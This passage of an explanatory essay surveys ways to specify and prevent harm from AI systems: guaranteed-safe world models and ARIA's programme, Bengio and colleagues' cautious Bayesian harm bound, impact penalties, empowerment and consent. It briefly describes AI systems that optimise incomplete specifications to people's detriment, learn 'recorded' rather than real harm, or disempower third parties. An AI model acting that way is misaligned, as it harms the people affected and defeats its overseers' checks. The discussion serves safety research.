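Overestimating a risk in this way protects him only against uncertainty about quantities in the model. If the drug also makes his hands shake, no range for s will reveal it, because the model has no equation for his hands. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor the system during use for signs that its world model is wrong, and to provide a backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

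Errors in the model weaken a guarantee more the longer it has to hold. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per day, a guarantee for a year holds with a probability of at least 0.999^365, or about 69%. To raise this to 99%, someone would have to know that the daily error rate was no more than about 1 in 36,000.

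Sceptics say the world is too complex for such models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making a system safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least has them written down, where others can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer written assumptions, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

The framework contains no view about wellbeing, so whoever writes the specification has to supply one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Even proving only that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the same advice can help one user and harm another. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but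 nobody has a reliable way to find out what it believes.

In an appendix, they sketch a definition of harm much like that of Beckers and colleagues (Halpern co-wrote both papers). The user again has to provide the utilities. Because the sketch uses only the simplest test for causation, it would imply that the heart attack did not harm Batman. They call it a starting point and describe applying it in a complex world model as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

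### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government funds, has committed £59 million to developing this approach. Dalrymple (2023) set out the beliefs behind it in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*. One was that people will eventually be able to build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing", and should start now.

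The programme has since moved towards software. In late 2025 it cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised AI for the work. In an interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership explained that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications in the physical world and made cybersecurity the priority. In its 2026 call for proposals, the agency sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

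Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from the cancelled strand to tools for writing and checking formal models. An appendix lists dozens of systems that these tools might eventually cover, including medical devices, robots that work near people, epidemics and clinical trials, but it does not include a model of human flourishing. The thesis gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This specification has a baseline and a rule for uncertainty, but it still needs a definition of "harmful".

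The programme is due to end in 2027, and its published plan contains no project to build such a model. This does not refute the 2023 belief, which was about what will be possible eventually. *The Guardian* interviewed Dalrymple in January 2026, and Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He thought the most realistic course was technical work to control and limit the damage.

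### A cautious limit on the probability of harm

A doctor may have several models of a new drug and not know which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to act safely in this situation. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leaves others to define it.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If it always uses the highest estimate, its most fearful member can veto every action. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible given the evidence.

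Suppose the doctor defines harm as losing the ability to play for good, and has three theories of how often the drug causes it. At first she thinks they are equally likely. Then she learns that five musicians have taken the drug and none came to harm. The probability of this result is 0.99^5, or 95%, if the drug harms 1% of patients, 59% if it harms 10%, and 8% if it harms 40%. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each theory's starting probability by how likely the theory made the result, then rescales the answers so that they add up to 100%:

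| Theory | Patients harmed | Probability after 5 unharmed patients | Probability after 10 unharmed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 59% | 72% |
| Moderate | 10% | 36% | 28% |
| Severe | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |

After five patients, the average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 6%. If she would accept a risk of up to 20%, averaging would lead her to offer the drug.

To apply the cautious method, she ranks the theories from most to least probable. She keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Her limit is the highest risk under any theory she keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this limit.

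If she wants to be 95% sure, δ is 0.05, and α must be less than 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167, so she chooses 0.016. After five patients, the severe theory has 5% of the total probability, which is above 1.6%, so she keeps it. The limit is 40%, and she doesn't offer the drug. After ten patients, the severe theory has 0.5%, so she drops it. The limit falls to 10%, and she can offer the drug to the violinist.

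Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler rule for independent observations from an unchanging source. The doctor multiplies each theory's probability by its risk, then uses the risk from the theory with the highest product as the limit. After five patients the products are 0.6%, 3.6% and 1.9%, so the limit is the moderate theory's risk, 10%. But this rule is certain to work only after enough observations, and the proof doesn't establish how many are enough. If the severe theory is true, 10% is far too low.

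Both rules require the true theory to be among the candidates. If the drug harms nobody for a year and then harms half of those who took it, all three theories are wrong, and the ten patients' good results in the first few months are misleading. The limit also covers only one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% probability of disaster, together carry a 93% probability of disaster.

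The method was tested in a simulated game in which a program repeatedly chooses among ten actions and dies if the reward from one of them is too high. With a very small α, the program rejected almost every action, so it rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a program that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to think the cautious method makes better decisions than averaging, though only the cautious method has a proof.

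More data cannot correct a bad definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts *recorded* harm. The two fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, but the theory of recorded harm fits better once the records omit some harm. If the clinic learns of harm only from complaints, a patient who doesn't complain because he no longer misses his violin will count as evidence that the drug is safe.

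The method also works only if somebody can draw a line between harmed and unharmed, and it treats all harms beyond that line as equally bad. The doctor could partly avoid this by setting separate limits for losing the violin, losing a job and dying.

### Prohibiting particular things

Some rules against causing harm don't mention harm. A manufacturer can limit how hard a robot presses on anyone's hand, or how much insulin a pump gives in an hour. The people who write such rules need to agree only that what they prohibit is nearly always bad for people, and hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can often agree on that.

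Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no set of rules can ever capture harm completely. The argument uses two quantities from information theory:

- H(O) is the *entropy* of harm, meaning how uncertain one is whether a case is harmful before consulting any rules. If half of all cases are harmful, it is 1 bit.
- I(O; I) is the *mutual information* between harm and the specification, meaning how much of that uncertainty the specification removes.

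The theorem is that I(O; I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains. Young sketches a proof from two premises:

1. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would determine completely what is harmful.

The second premise only defines "perfect", so the argument depends on the first. By a standard identity, H(O) − I(O; I) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once we know the specification. The first premise, that harm contains information the specification lacks, therefore assumes that this quantity is greater than zero, which is the theorem itself.

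The fact that something is external to a system doesn't imply that the system's specification of it is incomplete. Suppose half the patients on a ward are allergic to penicillin, so H(O) is 1 bit. The allergies are external to the prescribing software, but if a nurse enters an accurate list of the allergic patients, that list removes the whole bit. A specification of harm only has to mark the boundary between harmful and harmless. Young compares a specification with a map, which can't contain everything about its territory, but a map can still mark one boundary correctly.

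In a later paper, Young derives the inequality from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source, and the claim that harm is external. Software trained on a hospital's records therefore can't contain more information about harm than the records do. But this doesn't imply that the records must leave something out, so this version depends on the same premise.

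Young also limits the theorem to concepts with some ambiguity or dependence on context, and expresses this as H(O) > 0. But H(O) is above zero whenever some cases are harmful and others aren't, however clear the difference. Young has a better measure of ambiguity, called semantic entropy, which is higher the more people's interpretations of a word vary, but the results about it are conjectures. And if people mean different things by "harm" and none of them is mistaken, there is no single truth about harm that a specification could fail to capture.

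*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems of this kind and finds that some are too specific, or make implicit assumptions that limit their use. Young's theorem seems to make such assumptions. Its conclusion is probably true anyway, for less formal reasons. People disagree about what wellbeing is, the same event can be good for one person and bad for another, and nobody can foresee every way of hurting someone.

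We would learn very little about partial specifications even from a sound proof, because a list that omits one harm in a million and a list that omits half would both count as incomplete. Young proposes measuring the gap by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), the share of the uncertainty that the system captures. In an invented example with 1,000 medical emergencies, the uncertainty is 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5. This is more useful than the theorem, but it doesn't measure severity, so a system that misses a bruise could score the same as one that misses a death.

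People have long relied on incomplete agreements. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that no contract can cover every possible situation, and that real contracts depend on an outside structure to fill the gaps. A hospital that tells a nurse to keep a patient's pain below 4 doesn't have to add that she mustn't keep him unconscious all week to do it. A program lacks that background unless somebody supplies it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the problem to specifications that can't be revised, and doesn't conclude that specifying values is useless. A hospital that adds to its list of prohibitions after every accident will still respond to new kinds of accident only after they happen, but it won't keep making the same mistake.

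An incomplete list is more dangerous when a system searches hard for the best action the list allows. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives conditions under which a system that endlessly pursues only some of the things a person values will make the person's life arbitrarily bad, by taking resources from the other things they value. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by doing more.

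Young recommends physical limits on an AI system's speed, force and reach, which hold regardless of what its software does. This is sensible for robots, but it can't protect anyone from what a chatbot writes.

### Preserving a person's options

Other researchers have tried to prevent harm without deciding what is good for people, by limiting how much AI systems change the world. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes Armstrong and Levinstein's (2017) proposal to subtract a large penalty for impact from an AI system's utility. They measure impact by comparing the probabilities of different states of the world with their probabilities if the system had never existed. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's baseline, this one allows for people who heal or age on their own.

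An *impact penalty* doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Relieving a man's pain counts as impact, just as causing it does. If the penalty is high, the system does almost nothing, but a low penalty still allows changes that are small overall and terrible for one person, such as giving someone a few milligrams of poison.

*Empowerment* concerns the person more directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next:

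empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S)

- A is the sequence of actions the person takes over some fixed period.
- S is the situation at the end of it.
- I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, meaning how much the person's choice of actions affects which situation results. One finds the largest value by trying every way of mixing the available actions.

If each action reliably leads to a different result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the person can bring about. A woman who can steer her wheelchair left or right has 1 bit of empowerment. If a fault sends the chair the wrong way 10% of the time, she has 0.53 bits, and if it turns at random she has none. We can see that the fault matters without a theory of wellbeing.

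Suppose that on a free evening the violinist can practise, watch television, walk to the shops or visit a friend. He has four options, or 2 bits. The drug stops him practising, but it reduces his pain, so he can also cycle, garden or go dancing. He then has six options, or about 2.6 bits, so by this measure the drug empowers him. The measure gives playing the violin no more weight than watching television. Capability theorists would count only the abilities that matter, but anyone who selects or weights the options by importance needs a list of goods again.

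Developers have begun to use empowerment to train assistants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a programming assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the real choices to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. This is encouraging for programming tools, but the study measured what people preferred, in a small group doing one kind of task.

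More options can leave someone worse off. A man who is trying to stop smoking may be better off with no cigarettes in the house. A bank clerk's ability to open the safe gives robbers a reason to threaten the clerk. An old woman's relatives can press her to sell her home only because she is able to sell it. People also give up options deliberately when they marry or make a promise, and an assistant that tried to keep every option open would get in their way.

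Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed that, in simulated worlds with more than one person, an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence and rewards. Training the assistant to empower both people reduced this effect, but its user then did less well.

Adding up everyone's empowerment wouldn't always prevent such harm. Suppose the violinist's building has one practice room, and a robot gives him the only key. His options rise from four to eight, a gain of 1 bit. His housebound neighbour, who could previously use the room or stay in her flat, can now only stay in her flat, a loss of 1 bit. Their total empowerment hasn't changed, but she has no choice left. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025)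 proposes a measure that penalises inequality in people's power. To use it, someone must decide how much more the neighbour's options matter than the violinist's.

Empowerment seems more useful for detecting harm than as a goal. Death, paralysis and imprisonment remove most or all of a person's options, and they are nearly always bad for people. But the measure misses suffering that leaves someone's options intact. If the violinist's pain doubled and he could still do everything he did before, his empowerment would not change.

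### Asking for consent

The doctor could also tell the violinist what she knows about the drug and what nobody knows, and let him decide. Consent differs from preference because a man can want a drug without agreeing to take it, and agreeing changes what others may do to him. A surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees to it, but the same operation on a patient who refuses would be assault, and she can tell the two apart without a theory of wellbeing.

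For the same reason, consent can't show that an action is harmless. If the violinist takes the drug and permanently loses his ability to play, the drug has harmed him, even if his doctor did nothing wrong. A harm check that treated every treatment a patient consented to as harmless would miss most of the harm that doctors do.

Consent counts for little unless the person is informed, able to decide and free from undue pressure. What they need to know depends partly on who they are. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a diabetic woman whose doctor had not told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought the risk of serious injury was very small and that women who were told would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities.

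The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The violinist's doctor therefore has to mention the risk of slightly slower fingers, even though most patients might not care about it.

English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice isn't enough to prove otherwise. An adult lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding, remembering or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a decision. If the new drug dulls the violinist's thinking, his agreement to continue may be less reliable than his agreement to start. Provided the drug's effects are reversible, he and his doctor could decide beforehand that he will stop after a month, wait until the drug has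 left his body, and then choose again.

Pressure can also invalidate consent. A police officer who attended a compulsory debriefing because he feared for his job did not freely consent to it, even if he signed a form.

An action sometimes affects people who haven't agreed to it. The violinist can accept the risk to his own playing, but he can't consent for the other members of his quartet, who may lose their income. He has no duty to get their permission, because the decision is about his own body. A company that wants to test driverless cars on public roads can't give that reason, and it can't ask every pedestrian. If it needed everyone's consent, one person could stop the tests, and if it needed only a majority's, the minority would bear a risk they had refused.

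Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally deliberate together to set acceptable levels of risk, and Ammann plans research on how to combine their preferences fairly. Such a procedure can make a decision legitimate, but someone who voted against the decision, such as a pedestrian who opposed allowing cars, hasn't consented to being harmed as a result.

Others can't consent at all. An unconscious patient may have left instructions, or her family may know what she would have wanted. The six-month-old baby's parents can consent for him to the treatment that might cause deafness, but English courts can overrule them if they think their decision is against his best interests. To apply that test, a judge has to decide how good a life without hearing would be for him.
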